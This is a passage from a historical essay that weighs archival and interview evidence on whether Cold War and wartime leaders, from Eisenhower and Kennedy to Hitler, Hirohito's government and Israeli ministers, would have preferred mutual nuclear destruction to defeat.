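The policy dates from a time when it looked less suicidal. In October 1953 the National Security Council (1953) adopted a basic security policy that relied heavily on nuclear weapons, in which the United States had a large lead. In 1956 and 1957 NATO decided to add short-range "tactical" nuclear weapons. By 1961 the Soviet Union also had tactical weapons and could destroy American cities.

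Suppose the Soviet army is winning in Germany. If NATO doesn't use nuclear weapons, it loses Western Europe. If it does, it saves Western Europe unless the war becomes general and ruins everyone. By the decision rule, first use then makes sense only if e, which here measures how bad it is to lose Europe, is higher than the chance of general war. A president who put that chance at 30% in 1953 needed an e above 0.3. If his successor put it at 90% in 1961, the same promise required an e above 0.9. And if nuclear weapons could no longer save Europe at all, only a leader with an e above 1 would use them. (These percentages are invented.)

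The allies also objected that a war fought with tactical weapons might spare the United States and the Soviet Union but would devastate the countries in between. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, McNamara agreed with the former West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt that carrying out NATO's policy would have destroyed the alliance instead of defending it.

### Why make a promise you wouldn't keep?

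Suppose Soviet leaders would gain 1 unit by seizing West Berlin unopposed and lose 20 units in a nuclear war. They would leave the city alone if they put the chance of an American nuclear response above 1 in 21, or just under 5%. The American president's actual willingness to fight doesn't enter this calculation, so a president who would never fight for Berlin could deter Soviet leaders as well as one who would, provided he kept his intentions secret.

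Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the late 1960s, reckoned that a 5% chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that Europeans needed a 95% chance to feel safe. To reassure allies, a president therefore had to sound far more certain to retaliate than deterrence alone required.

Soviet planners also made threats for effect. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a Pentagon-funded study by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, includes interviews with General Andrian Danilevich, who had helped write the General Staff's secret manual on strategy. He said Moscow had promised a full-scale reply to even a limited American strike on its territory "because we thought it would play a deterrent role". In private, the General Staff had considered limited replies as well.

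### Eisenhower in private

Eisenhower told the British ambassador that he personally "would rather be atomized than communized." History News Network's *The Real Eisenhower*, an essay based mainly on declassified documents, collects similar remarks. Eisenhower told the Queen of Greece that living under communism would be "too big a price to be alive", and that he would not want his children or grandchildren to live under Moscow. Taken literally, these remarks imply that his e for the loss of national independence was above 1.

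The remarks were private, so he wasn't trying to frighten Moscow. But both listeners came from countries that relied on American protection, and he may have wanted to reassure them. Saying you would rather die than live under a tyranny is also easier than making that choice for 180 million people. The essay also quotes him as saying that he might be the last person alive "but there wouldn't be any surrender", but there he was talking about a third world war that had already begun.

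Eisenhower's view of how bad a nuclear war would be also varied. He sometimes spoke as if the United States would recover, and he ordered officials to keep their assumptions about damage low enough to make planning feasible. But he told his cabinet that after a nuclear war the country would have to be run as "one big camp", under severe regimentation, which sounds much like the fate he wanted to prevent. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said that the government should reconsider its assumption that anyone could win a general nuclear war, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 394th Meeting of the National Security Council*. The war policy Eisenhower approved in 1959 still aimed "to prevail". Yet he had told Dulles that getting rid of nuclear weapons would be a great step forward for the world, according to the same office's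 *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles*.

He made his clearest statement about Europe at one of his first meetings with the National Security Council, when he said that if the Soviets tried to overrun it, "we should have no recourse but to go to war." There is little reason to doubt him, since he was speaking to the officials who would have to plan that war, and the United States was still well ahead of the Soviets.

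### Quemoy, 1958

In August 1958 China began shelling Quemoy, an island a few miles off its coast held by the rival Chinese government on Taiwan. The United States backed Taiwan, and American commanders drew up plans for nuclear strikes on the mainland.

The most detailed account is Halperin's *The 1958 Taiwan Straits Crisis* (1966), a top-secret history based on State Department and military files. The government censored dozens of pages before releasing it. In 2021 Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear crises at RAND in the same years as Halperin, drew attention to a complete copy on his website. The announcement there, *Daniel Ellsberg Makes New Unauthorized Disclosure*, says the cuts had hidden how seriously American leaders considered using nuclear weapons.

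According to the restored pages, Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told State Department officials that bombing the planned targets would almost certainly bring nuclear retaliation against Taiwan, and possibly against the American bases on Okinawa. He said that to defend the islands, "the consequences had to be accepted" (Consortium News, *Eisenhower Rejected Military Demands for Nuclear War on China*, 2021). China did not test a nuclear weapon until 1964, so the retaliation would have had to come from the Soviet Union or with its help. Savage's *New York Times* report on the study, *Risk of Nuclear War Over Taiwan in 1958* (2021), says the commanders accepted the risk of retaliation and the millions of deaths it might involve.

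Twining's willingness to accept nuclear retaliation over Quemoy is startling, because the island wasn't American and Taiwan could survive without it. But he was speaking of retaliation in Asia, so he may have thought that the United States itself would escape. If so, he was willing to let other people suffer for the island, but he wasn't choosing general war over its loss.

Accounts of Eisenhower's position differ. Consortium News stresses that he rejected the chiefs' demands. Halperin told the National Security Archive (2021) that Eisenhower decided to help defend Quemoy without consulting Congress and "appeared to be ready to use nuclear weapons". Both may be right, since he could have refused to start with nuclear weapons but been ready to use them if conventional bombing failed. China eased the shelling in October, so he never had to decide whether to use them.

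### Berlin, 1958–59

That November Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to end their occupation of West Berlin. Otherwise, he said, he would hand control of the routes into the city to East Germany. The Soviet army far outnumbered the about 11,000 Western troops there.

On 6 March 1959 Eisenhower briefed two groups from Congress, and his son John, an army major, wrote up the meetings. According to the CIA's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* (1959), Eisenhower said at the morning meeting that the question was whether Americans had the nerve "to push our chips into the pot". He admitted that firmness might lead to a miscalculation and then general war, but said this was "only a possibility". He said he was "absolutely certain that we are defeated" if the country chose appeasement.

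Eisenhower was comparing a certain defeat with a possible war, and he thought the war unlikely. He listed Korea, Vietnam, Lebanon and the Taiwan Strait as places where the communists had bluffed to the last moment and then backed out. He also thought Khrushchev wanted war no more than he did. If he put the chance of general war at 5% and otherwise expected to keep Berlin, an e of just over 0.05 would have justified risking war.

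A second *Memorandum of Conference with the President* (1959) records that, in the afternoon, Eisenhower and two of the visitors agreed that any war would be all-out. Senator William Fulbright then asked whether the United States would reply with atomic weapons if the East Germans blew up the bridges on the road to Berlin and fired rifles at the American engineers who came to repair them. Eisenhower admitted that the course of action was "not entirely clear". He didn't believe he would ever have to decide on all-out war, but if he did, "we must have the crust to follow through."

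The plans were cautious at first. Another *Memorandum of Conference with the President* (1959), from the day before, describes measures leading up to a small probe along the road to Berlin. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's official history, Eisenhower and Twining thought modest steps would be enough to make the Soviets avoid a confrontation.

Five days after the briefings, a reporter asked Eisenhower about using nuclear weapons to defend Berlin, and he replied that he didn't know how you could free anything with them (Eisenhower, *The President's News Conference*, 1959). A leader who is bluffing normally sounds tougher in public than in private. Eisenhower did the opposite, which is evidence that he meant what he told Congress. But he had also assured his visitors that foreign diplomats, including Soviet ones, already knew that the United States would accept war if necessary. He may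 have thought the threat was reaching Moscow well enough without his having to alarm the public or the allies.

### Kennedy, de Gaulle and Berlin

Khrushchev let his deadline pass but renewed the demand in 1961. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, wrote a paper urging Kennedy to stand firm. In a memo quoted by The American Prospect, the White House aide Arthur Schlesinger objected that Acheson's plan "hinges on our willingness to face nuclear war" and that nobody had defined what this meant. Schlesinger wrote that the Pentagon should have to tell Kennedy concretely what a nuclear war would be like before he made such a decision.

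In September Carl Kaysen, another White House aide, wrote a study of a limited surprise attack. American bombers would try to destroy the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces on the ground, whereas the existing plan would have killed a large part of the population of the communist countries. The Soviet forces were still small, and Kaysen thought the attack had a fair chance of working, although any surviving weapons might kill millions of Americans. Kennedy never ordered the attack, but the study affects how we read his promises, because a president who thought he could disarm the enemy first would need a much lower e to fight for Berlin than one who expected mutual destruction.

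Charles de Gaulle, the president of France, did not expect the Americans to fight a nuclear war for Europe. When Kennedy visited Paris at the start of June 1961, he told de Gaulle that Europe's defence and America's were the same thing, and that losing Europe would mean "a certain defeat for the United States", according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961). De Gaulle still thought the United States would use nuclear weapons only if it felt its own territory was directly threatened. He politely said he believed Kennedy, but asked at what moment the Americans would act, adding that "if he were in the President's place, he would not know that either."

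De Gaulle was arguing for a French bomb, so he had an interest in doubting the American promise to use nuclear weapons for Europe. Kennedy pointed out that the Germans could doubt a French promise in the same way. De Gaulle answered that the Rhine is much narrower than the Atlantic. A few weeks earlier his foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, had told the American ambassador more bluntly that it was "entirely unrealistic" to think Washington would start a strategic nuclear war because the Soviets were overrunning Germany or France, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in France to the Department of State*. He expected a war that would destroy Western Europe and then perhaps liberate what little was left.

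The Americans privately shared some of these worries. According to another *Telegram From the Embassy in France to the Department of State*, they told de Gaulle that NATO's reliance on tactical nuclear weapons, now that both sides had them, tended to lead to inaction in a crisis such as Berlin, and he agreed. The Kennedy administration wanted more conventional forces so that it would not have to use nuclear weapons so early. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*, the White House asked for ways to raise the threshold for using them further.

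After the Paris talks, the two presidents nonetheless confirmed "the identity of their views" on Berlin in their *Joint Statement Following Discussions*. In Frankfurt in June 1963, Kennedy said that new missiles had made the United States vulnerable, and that this only reinforced the American view that "your defense and ours is indivisible".

Some lines of the Paris record are still classified, including parts of Kennedy's assurances. They might show how far he was prepared to go, but he was trying to persuade de Gaulle, so even an explicit pledge would not settle whether he meant it.

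### McNamara's advice

In his memoir *In Retrospect* (McNamara and VanDeMark 1995), McNamara describes long private conversations in which he advised first Kennedy and then Johnson never to initiate the use of nuclear weapons "under any circumstances". He writes, "I believe they accepted my recommendations." None of the three could say so publicly, because the advice contradicted NATO policy. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, he dates the first conversation to 1961 and calls first use against a nuclear-armed opponent "suicide".

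If McNamara's account is accurate, the American promise to Europe was a bluff for most of the 1960s. But he was recalling private conversations, and he offers only his own belief that the presidents agreed. He published the account in *The Military Role of Nuclear Weapons*, a 1983 *Foreign Affairs* article summarised by Bellizzi (2013). By then both presidents were dead, and he was arguing that NATO should depend less on nuclear weapons.

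Some contemporary evidence conflicts with the claim that Kennedy had ruled out using nuclear weapons in 1961. In October 1962, he told the Joint Chiefs that losing Berlin would leave him only the nuclear option. He may have been telling them what they expected to hear, since he was trying to talk them out of attacking Cuba and the danger to Berlin was his best argument.

In December 1963 McNamara told NATO ministers that Johnson had "unambiguously reaffirmed" the American commitment, according to Coleman's *Robert McNamara's Report to NATO in December 1963*. He would have had to say this whether or not his later account of his advice to the two presidents is true. He probably gave some such advice, because it fits his efforts to reduce NATO's dependence on nuclear weapons. It is much less certain that either president decided to follow it.

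Other officials were similarly frank after they retired. A speaker in WGBH's *Nuclear vs. Conventional Deterrent in Europe* says six of eight former heads of Britain's armed forces would never recommend first use. Retired officials no longer need to bluff, but they also don't face the consequences of saying the threat was empty.

### Brezhnev and the button

The best-known story about a Soviet leader's private feelings comes from John Hines's interview with Danilevich in Moscow on 21 September 1992. Danilevich said that in 1972 the General Staff showed Leonid Brezhnev and his colleagues that an American first strike would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85% of the country's industry. Brezhnev and the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, were "visibly terrified". Brezhnev then had to press a button to launch three real missiles with dummy warheads. He turned pale, his hand trembled,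 and he repeatedly asked the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, whether it was definitely just an exercise.

Danilevich said he was standing next to Grechko, so this is eyewitness testimony, but he gave it twenty years later. He had also said in an earlier interview, in December 1990, that Brezhnev trembled when exercises required a nuclear decision. His accounts are consistent, but the earlier one isn't independent confirmation. Burr and Savranskaya, who published the interviews in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009), note the usual problems of selective memory and the passage of time. They also report testimony that Kosygin forbade officials even to discuss a pre-emptive strike.

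In the exercise, the Americans had already attacked, so Brezhnev was not choosing between defeat and catastrophe. The story suggests that he dreaded nuclear war, which weakens any claim that Soviet leaders considered it a tolerable way to win. It doesn't show what he would have done to avoid losing Eastern Europe.

Danilevich thought Soviet leaders were capable of using nuclear weapons. "If we reached a certain threshold we would have pushed the button," he said, "especially under Khrushchev." But he also conceded that when the time came, "you might not find the man who will press that button." He had spent the Cuban crisis at a command post with Soviet forces in Poland, where he and his colleagues were sure war would begin within a day. He was far from the meetings where Khrushchev decided to withdraw the missiles.

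After 1972 the General Staff suppressed the study and adjusted later models to make nuclear war look less destructive, for example by assuming that some warheads would miss or fail to explode. Eisenhower had ordered his planners to do something similar. If leaders relied on such figures, they might have risked a war they would have refused if they had known how destructive it would be.

### Orders from the dead

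Each new British prime minister handwrites a letter to the commanders of the country's four nuclear missile submarines, and each submarine carries a copy in a safe. The commander opens it only if an attack has destroyed the British government. According to The Independent, the commander first checks, among other things, whether BBC radio's morning news programme, *Today*, is still on the air.

Two politicians gave opposite answers when they said whether they would have retaliated. The American Prospect's *Human Button* (2008) summarises a BBC radio documentary that includes an old interview with James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979. Callaghan said he would have retaliated even if Britain had already been destroyed, but that he had terrible doubts about it and could never have forgiven himself if he had survived. Healey said he would not have retaliated, as Arms Control Wonk's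 *Trident on the Radio* (2008) also reports. He had to hide this during exercises to keep his job.

Healey is a clear example of a minister who took part in a threat he had decided not to carry out. But neither man was saying whether he preferred destruction to defeat, because by the time a commander opened the letter, Britain would already have lost everything the threat was meant to protect. On the scale used here, that catastrophe is worth 0 whether or not the submarine fires, so the choice doesn't depend on e. It depends on other things, such as revenge, a sense of duty, the wish to stop the attacker from dominating the survivors, and pity for the millions who would die in the retaliation.

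A prime minister who would give up Berlin, or even accept occupation, to avoid nuclear war might still order retaliation after a nuclear attack. One who considered occupation worse than death might see no point in retaliating. The letters of last resort would be unusually honest evidence of what prime ministers chose, because no enemy or ally reads them, but officials destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

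### Making the promise hard to break

The strongest evidence that some leaders were serious is that their governments backed the threats with preparations. The United States kept thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe. In the National Security Archive's *Halperin Interview* (2021), Halperin says that the American forces in the Taiwan Strait in 1958 were equipped and trained only for nuclear war, and that officials called ordinary explosives "obsolete iron bombs". If he is right, a president would have had trouble fighting there without nuclear weapons.

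Eisenhower also authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons without asking him first. The President and the Bomb's *NSC 5602/1 Basic National Security Policy* quotes a policy paper that left the decision to the president but referred to "such authorization as may be given in advance". The Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy* lists the top-secret instructions that the Joint Chiefs prepared for commanders in the Atlantic and Europe, for use in emergencies when there was no time to reach the president.

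Because these instructions were secret, Eisenhower can't have issued them mainly for show. He accepted a greater risk that an officer would start a nuclear war by mistake so that an enemy could not prevent a response by killing the president or cutting his communications. This is good evidence that he intended to fight if the Soviets attacked, but weaker evidence that he would have started a nuclear war to avoid losing Berlin, since he was guarding mainly against a surprise attack.

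Preparations like these can also lead to a war the leader doesn't want. Kennedy told de Gaulle that some American companies and battalions in Europe had their own nuclear weapons, so "a local unpleasantness" over Berlin might lead to their use. He wanted tighter control. A surrounded battalion could have carried out NATO's promise by firing its weapons, even if Kennedy had privately decided to give up the city.

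Soviet engineers worked on a more extreme version, known as Dead Hand, that would launch the missiles without a human order if its sensors detected nuclear explosions. Danilevich said the government judged it too dangerous and stopped developing it. Several other officials told the same interviewers that it was deployed, to be switched on only in a crisis. Switching it on would have made retaliation nearly certain, but a leader could still have conceded defeat before the other side attacked.

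## Has any leader preferred destruction to defeat?

There is no good evidence that any leader with nuclear weapons has preferred the ruin of both sides to defeat. Adolf Hitler came closest to such a choice in March 1945, when he ordered the destruction of much of what Germans would need to survive after losing the war. But he had no means of ruining his enemies too, and his own officials obstructed the order. In August 1945, some Japanese officers wanted the whole nation to die fighting, but the emperor decided to surrender. The other well-known cases are either threats or remarks and last-resort plans by people who expected their side to survive.

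Under the decision rule, a choice shows that a leader's e was above 1 only if the leader could still have accepted defeat and had no hope left of winning or getting better terms.

### Hitler's demolition order

By March 1945 Allied armies were inside Germany on both fronts. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, told Hitler in a memorandum that the economy could last only four to eight more weeks and urged him to focus on helping the population survive, according to the National WWII Museum's *Sealing the Third Reich's Downfall*. On 19 March Hitler instead ordered the destruction of all transport, communications, industry and supplies in Germany that the enemy might use.

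Hitler's order and Speer's reply, both reprinted in *Hitler’s “Scorched Earth” Decree (Nero Decree)* (Hitler and Speer, 1945), give different reasons for the demolitions. In the order, Hitler presents them as a way to win. He says they would weaken the enemy's advance, and that Germans were wrong to expect to reuse these installations after recapturing lost territory, because the enemy would leave only scorched earth behind. A leader who believed this would be sacrificing factories for victory, so the order alone doesn't show that he preferred destruction to defeat.

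Speer's letter of 29 March is the important evidence. In it, Speer reminded Hitler of saying, on the evening before the order, that if the war was lost, the nation would be lost too, and that there was no need to preserve what people would require for even a primitive existence. Hitler had also said that the nation had proved the weaker one, that the future belonged to "the stronger eastern nation", and that the best Germans were already dead.

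Speer later used the letter in his defence at the Nuremberg trials, where he had reason to present himself as the man who had tried to save German industry. But he had addressed the letter to Hitler, who would have known if it misquoted him. Speer added "unless I have misunderstood you", and recalled that Hitler had once said the leadership must save the nation from a heroic end if the war was lost. Hitler may therefore have held this view only in the last weeks, or only in some moods.

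If Speer reported him accurately, Hitler preferred a ruined Germany to a defeated but intact one, which puts his e above 1. However, the ruin would have been Germany's alone, and the Allies would have occupied a poorer country. Hitler had also conceded that the future belonged to the Soviet Union, which doesn't fit a wish to destroy his enemies too. We can't tell whether he would have used a weapon that could destroy everyone.

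Hitler also depended on others to carry out the demolitions. His demolition order made the army responsible for military installations and the Gauleiters, the party's regional bosses, responsible for industry and supplies. Speer got his ministry put in charge of the demolitions, and it then blocked many of them with help from the army and the civil administration. Hitler issued amended orders on 30 March and 7 April, and the surviving papers contain handwritten corrections by both men, so even at this stage a minister could bargain with him over the wording.

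### Japan in August 1945

Japan's leaders were fighting to preserve the *kokutai*, or national polity, a vague term for a political order centred on the emperor. Hasegawa (2007) argues in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion* that all of these leaders, civilian as well as military, were prepared to sacrifice millions more Japanese lives for it. According to the *Atlantic* article *The Emperor's Speech*, civilians were told in propaganda that "the hundred million" might have to die "like shattered jewels".

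Some members of Japan's elite were less willing to treat defeat as the end. In February 1945 Prince Fumimaro Konoe, a former prime minister, told the emperor in the *Konoe Memorial* (Konoe, 1945) that defeat was inevitable but would not in itself endanger the national polity. He worried more about a communist revolution afterwards. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) quotes a July cable in which Japan's ambassador in Moscow called it pointless to prove one's devotion to the emperor "by wrecking the State".

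The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August, killing at least 70,000 people immediately. On 9 August the Soviet Union invaded Japanese-held Manchuria, and the United States dropped a second atomic bomb on Nagasaki. Japan's six-member Supreme War Council met that morning and split evenly. Three members would surrender if the imperial house survived. The other three, army minister Korechika Anami and the two military chiefs of staff, also wanted Japan to avoid occupation, disarm its own forces and run its own war crimes trials.

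Anami's group did not expect to win but was gambling on a milder defeat. According to HistoryNet, they wanted to hurt the enemy badly enough to get a negotiated surrender that would preserve the *kokutai*. Suppose Anami valued surrender on the Allies' terms at 0.2, a negotiated surrender at 0.6 and national destruction at 0. He would fight on if he saw more than a one-in-three chance of a negotiated surrender, even though his e for surrender on the Allies' terms would be only 0.8.

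Anami's hopes depended on an American invasion in which his troops could inflict heavy losses. If the Americans relied on atomic bombs instead, the high command had no strategy "short of national suicide", in the words of the National WWII Museum. Anami told his colleagues that the United States might have more than a hundred atomic bombs and that Tokyo might be next, but he did not change his position. He seems to have accepted national destruction, though he may have had some hope left. Hasegawa cites army planners who still expected an invasion and thought atomic bombs would be very hard to use on a battlefield where the two armies were close together.

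Torashiro Kawabe, the army's deputy chief of staff, came closer to passing the test. On the night of 9 August he wrote in his diary that fighting on would mean death, but that "to make peace with the enemy will mean ruin". He was determined to "have the entire Japanese people perish with the homeland as their deathbed pillow", to preserve the nation's pride for ever. He had nobody to frighten or impress in a diary, and taken at face value, the entry implies an e above 1.

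Kawabe gave up the idea of fighting on when he heard that the emperor had decided to surrender. On 9 August he had proposed martial law and a military dictatorship to keep the war going. Now he wrote, "Alas, everything is over," and admitted that he could not have promised victory either and had been driven by the feeling that he didn't want to surrender. He may have meant every word of the first entry and still have been unwilling to act on it against the emperor's wishes.

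Emperor Hirohito made that decision in the palace bomb shelter, at a meeting that began late on 9 August. Anami hinted at civil war, but the emperor sided with those who would surrender on one condition. The American reply was vague about the emperor's future, and the cabinet, which could act only unanimously, deadlocked again. On 14 August Hirohito told his ministers to accept, saying that more war would reduce the nation "to ashes". That night army officers tried to seize the palace and find the recording of his surrender speech. HistoryNet says that Anami sympathised with the plotters but in the end blocked the coup. He killed himself the next morning.

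Hasegawa thinks Hirohito wanted above all to save the imperial house, and doubts that he acted mainly out of pity for his people. Prime Minister Kantaro Suzuki warned on 13 August that if Japan delayed surrender, the Soviet Union would take the northern island of Hokkaido and "destroy the foundation of Japan". Historians disagree about whether the atomic bombs or the Soviet invasion mattered more in the decision. But surrendering to the Americans by then looked like the milder of two possible defeats, and it left the emperor some chance of keeping his throne.

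Even Kawabe's diary concerns national destruction rather than shared catastrophe, because fighting on would have destroyed Japan and killed many invaders but would not have ruined the United States.

### Why a ruler facing ruin may choose differently

According to CASSIS's *Dr. Ulrich Schlie on Hitler's “Nero Order” of 19 March 1945* (2025), the historian Ulrich Schlie thinks that Hitler ruthlessly equated his own fate with that of the German people. To put this idea into numbers, suppose a ruler gives a weight of w to keeping power and staying alive, and 1 − w to the survival of the people. Victory secures both and is worth 1, while catastrophe destroys both and is worth 0. A defeat in which the ruler loses power and life but the people survive is worth 1 − w, so e equals w.

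A ruler who gives the two equal weight has an e of 0.5. One who cares only about personal survival has an e of 1 and will take any gamble that offers some chance of victory, however many people it might kill. If there is no such chance, this ruler is indifferent between defeat and catastrophe, so selfishness alone can't raise e above 1. For e to exceed 1, a ruler must think it bad for the people to survive defeat. Hitler, in Speer's account, considered the survivors worthless, and Kawabe thought that living on after surrender would be a disgrace.

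Hirohito stood to lose far more than Truman or Gorbachev did in their distant wars, but the Allies' terms gave him a way to survive. If they had insisted on executing him, he would have had much less reason to surrender. A victor's plans for the losing ruler can therefore affect e as much as the ruler's character does.

### Mao on losing half of mankind

On 18 November 1957 Mao Zedong, China's leader, told a conference of communist parties in Moscow that a future war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, or more. He called the prospect "very scary" but said that losing half "would not be that bad", because the other side would have imposed the war. He had told Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, that the surviving half would live in a wholly socialist world and that the population would recover within a century.

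These words come from *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong’s Speech* (Mao, 1957), an English version of the Soviet record of what Mao's interpreter said. Mao later edited the Chinese text, so the Soviet record is probably the better guide to what the delegates heard.

Mao was describing a monstrous victory, in which about 1.35 billion people would die but imperialism would end and his own side would control the world. Someone who sincerely believed this might risk nuclear war without preferring destruction to defeat, as might the American officials who in 1958 expected to come out of a general war ahead.

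Mao also had a reason to sound calm. He spent most of the speech arguing that the West was weaker than it looked, to persuade delegates who were still in awe of American power. In the same speech he called for using "all means" to secure fifteen years of peace, in which he said the socialist countries would become unbeatable. China had no atomic bomb, only what he called "grenades", so he was talking about a war that the Soviet Union would have to fight. His retreat from the confrontation over Quemoy the following year also suggests caution.

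### Israel's plan of 1967

In May 1967 Egypt moved its army towards Israel, and many Israelis feared for their country's existence. *Interview with Yitzhak 'Ya’tza' Ya’akov by Avner Cohen* (Cohen, 1999) is the main account of what some officers prepared. Ya'akov, who oversaw weapons development for the army, said he and a colleague wrote an order for a nuclear explosion in the Sinai desert. They took it to the chief of staff, Yitzhak Rabin, who was still unwell after a collapse and signed it without saying much.

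Under the plan, a helicopter would carry an improvised nuclear device to a mountain near Abu Ageila, where Egyptian forces were concentrated, while paratroopers staged a diversion. A small team would assemble the device overnight and wait for Prime Minister Levi Eshkol to decide whether to use it. The officers envisioned using it if Egyptian troops had pushed deep into Israel or Egypt had already fired missiles. They especially feared chemical warheads, and had simulated a hundred-missile attack on Tel Aviv.

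Ya'akov called this a "doomsday operation". He expected to be about 1.5 kilometres from the explosion and wondered whether he would burn or be thrown into the air. According to JTA's *Six Day War expert Michael Oren rejects NYT report of nuclear doomsday* (2017), he said its code name was Samson, after the biblical hero who pulled down a temple on his enemies and himself. The plan was less suicidal than the name suggests, because it was meant to save the country, though the team might have died. Ya'akov said the aim was to shock Egypt into stopping or force the great powers to intervene, and "not at all" to kill as many Egyptians as possible.

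The plan therefore doesn't require an e above 1. Eshkol never had to decide, because Israel's air force won the war's decisive battle on the first day. Ya'akov himself was not sure he would have given the order.

Other Israelis dispute the story. Michael Oren, a historian and former ambassador, rejected it, and The Jerusalem Post's *Flouting the nuclear taboo* says the idea lasted only 24 hours and never became feasible. Somfalvi, in *Israeli researcher refutes NYT report that Israel had nuclear bomb in '67*, cites a researcher who denied that Israel had a bomb at the time. That disagreement may be partly about what counts as a bomb, because Ya'akov also said that nobody had yet begun work on one that an aircraft could carry. A second witness has since supported the claim that Israel had a nuclear device, according to The Times of Israel's *'I'd stand in this small room, stare at the object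 with awe'*, though that doesn't show how close anyone came to using it.

### Dayan and Meir, October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, and by the next day Syrian troops were advancing on the Golan Heights. The best-known account of the meeting that followed is in *Interview with Arnan 'Sini' Azaryahu by Avner Cohen* (Cohen, 2008). Azaryahu was an aide to Yisrael Galili, a minister close to Prime Minister Golda Meir. He waited in the corridor during the meeting and heard about it from Galili over lunch.

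As the meeting was breaking up, Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, said that since time was short, they should also prepare "a nuclear option for demonstration". He had already brought Shalheveth Freier, the head of the atomic energy commission, to wait outside for Meir's approval. Galili and the deputy prime minister, Yigal Allon, objected strongly, arguing that reserves were on their way to the Golan and that Israel could hold. Meir told Dayan to forget it. Galili worried that Dayan might not pass this on, so he went back to make sure Freier heard it from Meir herself.

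*The Significance of the Reputed Yom Kippur War Nuclear Affair* (Raz, 2014) quotes a more suicidal version of the story from Haim Bar-Lev, a general who spoke to Meir that day. Bar-Lev said Dayan had told her that the situation was desperate and that Israel should fall back on both fronts. If that didn't help, it should use "non-conventional means, as in 'let me die with the Philistines'", a reference to Samson's last words. But Bar-Lev was relaying Meir's account of what Dayan had said, so the biblical phrase could have come from any of the three. In another interview, Azaryahu described Dayan's idea as a threat or a test explosion, which fits a demonstration better than a suicidal attack.

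Writers also disagree about whether Israel put its nuclear forces on alert anyway. The journalist Seymour Hersh claimed that the meeting decided to arm nuclear weapons in case of total collapse. William Quandt, then on the US National Security Council staff, remembered intelligence that Israel had readied its Jericho missiles in the first days of the war, and guessed that they had nuclear warheads. Five researchers, including Cohen, accepted his testimony in 2013 and suggested that officials below Meir might have taken precautions without intending to signal to anyone. Raz thinks Quandt confused the dates, because Israel did deploy a Jericho battery after 17 October, in response to Soviet missiles in Egypt. Henry Kissinger and his deputy said they had never heard of an earlier alert, and no document confirming one has surfaced.

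Meir and Dayan disagreed mainly about how close Israel was to losing. Dayan thought its survival was in danger, while Allon and Galili expected to win with conventional weapons. Meir's refusal is therefore weak evidence of what she would have done if the Syrians had broken through. According to Azaryahu, the preparations were unwanted "for the time being". Dayan's request shows only that he wanted the option of a demonstration ready, not that he preferred mutual destruction.

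### Threats to take the world along

If a threat works, the leader who made it never has to choose between defeat and catastrophe. The leader's preference becomes clear only if the threat fails, or if the leader secretly orders something that has no value as a bluff. None of the three statements below meets either condition.

In a documentary released in March 2018, Vladimir Putin said that nuclear war would be a global catastrophe, but asked why anyone would need a world without Russia in it. People often quote the question alone, but he was explaining that Russia would use nuclear weapons after its warning system had confirmed that missiles were heading for Russia. His remark therefore doesn't depend on e, and neither do the British letters of last resort. When Russia faced a lesser defeat at Kherson in 2022, he withdrew his troops.

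A remark attributed to Asim Munir, Pakistan's army chief, fits the definition of e above 1 more closely. In August 2025 the Indian news site ThePrint reported that he had told guests at a dinner in Tampa, Florida, that Pakistan was a nuclear nation and would take half the world down with it if it thought it was going down. The guests had to leave their phones outside, so the quotation relies on what some of them remembered. Pakistan's foreign ministry accused India of twisting statements out of context and said Pakistan was a responsible nuclear power.

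Even if Munir used those words, he had a good reason to exaggerate. India has much stronger conventional forces, and the two countries had fought a short conflict that May. Pakistan is safer if India believes Pakistan's generals would rather destroy everything than lose. And Pakistan's arsenal, though growing, is far too small to destroy half the world directly.

The most extreme statement is attributed to Kim Jong Il, North Korea's leader until 2011. In the usual version, his father asks a group of commanders what they would do if they lost a war with the United States. Kim Jong Il replies that he would destroy the earth, because it would be no good without North Korea. The exchange is usually dated to the early 1990s, more than ten years before the country's first nuclear test, but the story circulates without a transcript or a reliable date. North Korean propaganda has used it to praise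 his resolve, so it is better evidence of how the regime wanted people to see him than of what he would have done.

### How many cases survive

No leader in these cases both had the means to ruin both sides and clearly preferred that to defeat. If destroying only one's own nation counts, Hitler probably qualifies, though the evidence is mainly Speer's testimony. Kawabe also qualifies for as long as he meant what he wrote, but he was a deputy, and his government chose otherwise. Castro's 1962 letter remains doubtful evidence of such a preference, and he didn't control the missiles.

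Colleagues and subordinates blocked the most destructive course in three of these cases. Speer obstructed Hitler, Allon and Galili helped to stop Dayan, and Hirohito overruled the army with the help of advisers who had worked to persuade him. But colleagues can also block a surrender. Anami and the chiefs of staff held up the decision in Tokyo for days with only half the votes on the council. The National WWII Museum's *To Bear the Unbearable* adds that peace also required the armed forces to obey the government's decision, and they had a long history of defying civilian authority.

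Hitler's failure to wreck Germany is only partly reassuring. To demolish the country's industry, he needed the cooperation of thousands of people in hundreds of places, any of whom could delay or disobey, while a nuclear strike needs far fewer people. No ruler with a nuclear arsenal has yet faced advancing enemy armies with no prospect of surviving defeat, so we don't know whether the people needed to launch a strike would refuse.

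## Why did leaders who feared catastrophe still risk it?

Leaders who consider nuclear war the worst possible outcome can still move towards it, because they usually face a choice between defeat and a small chance of war, and they hope the other side will give way in time. They may also overlook some of the danger, lose control of their own forces, or care more about staying in office than about the territory in dispute.

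### The threat that leaves something to chance

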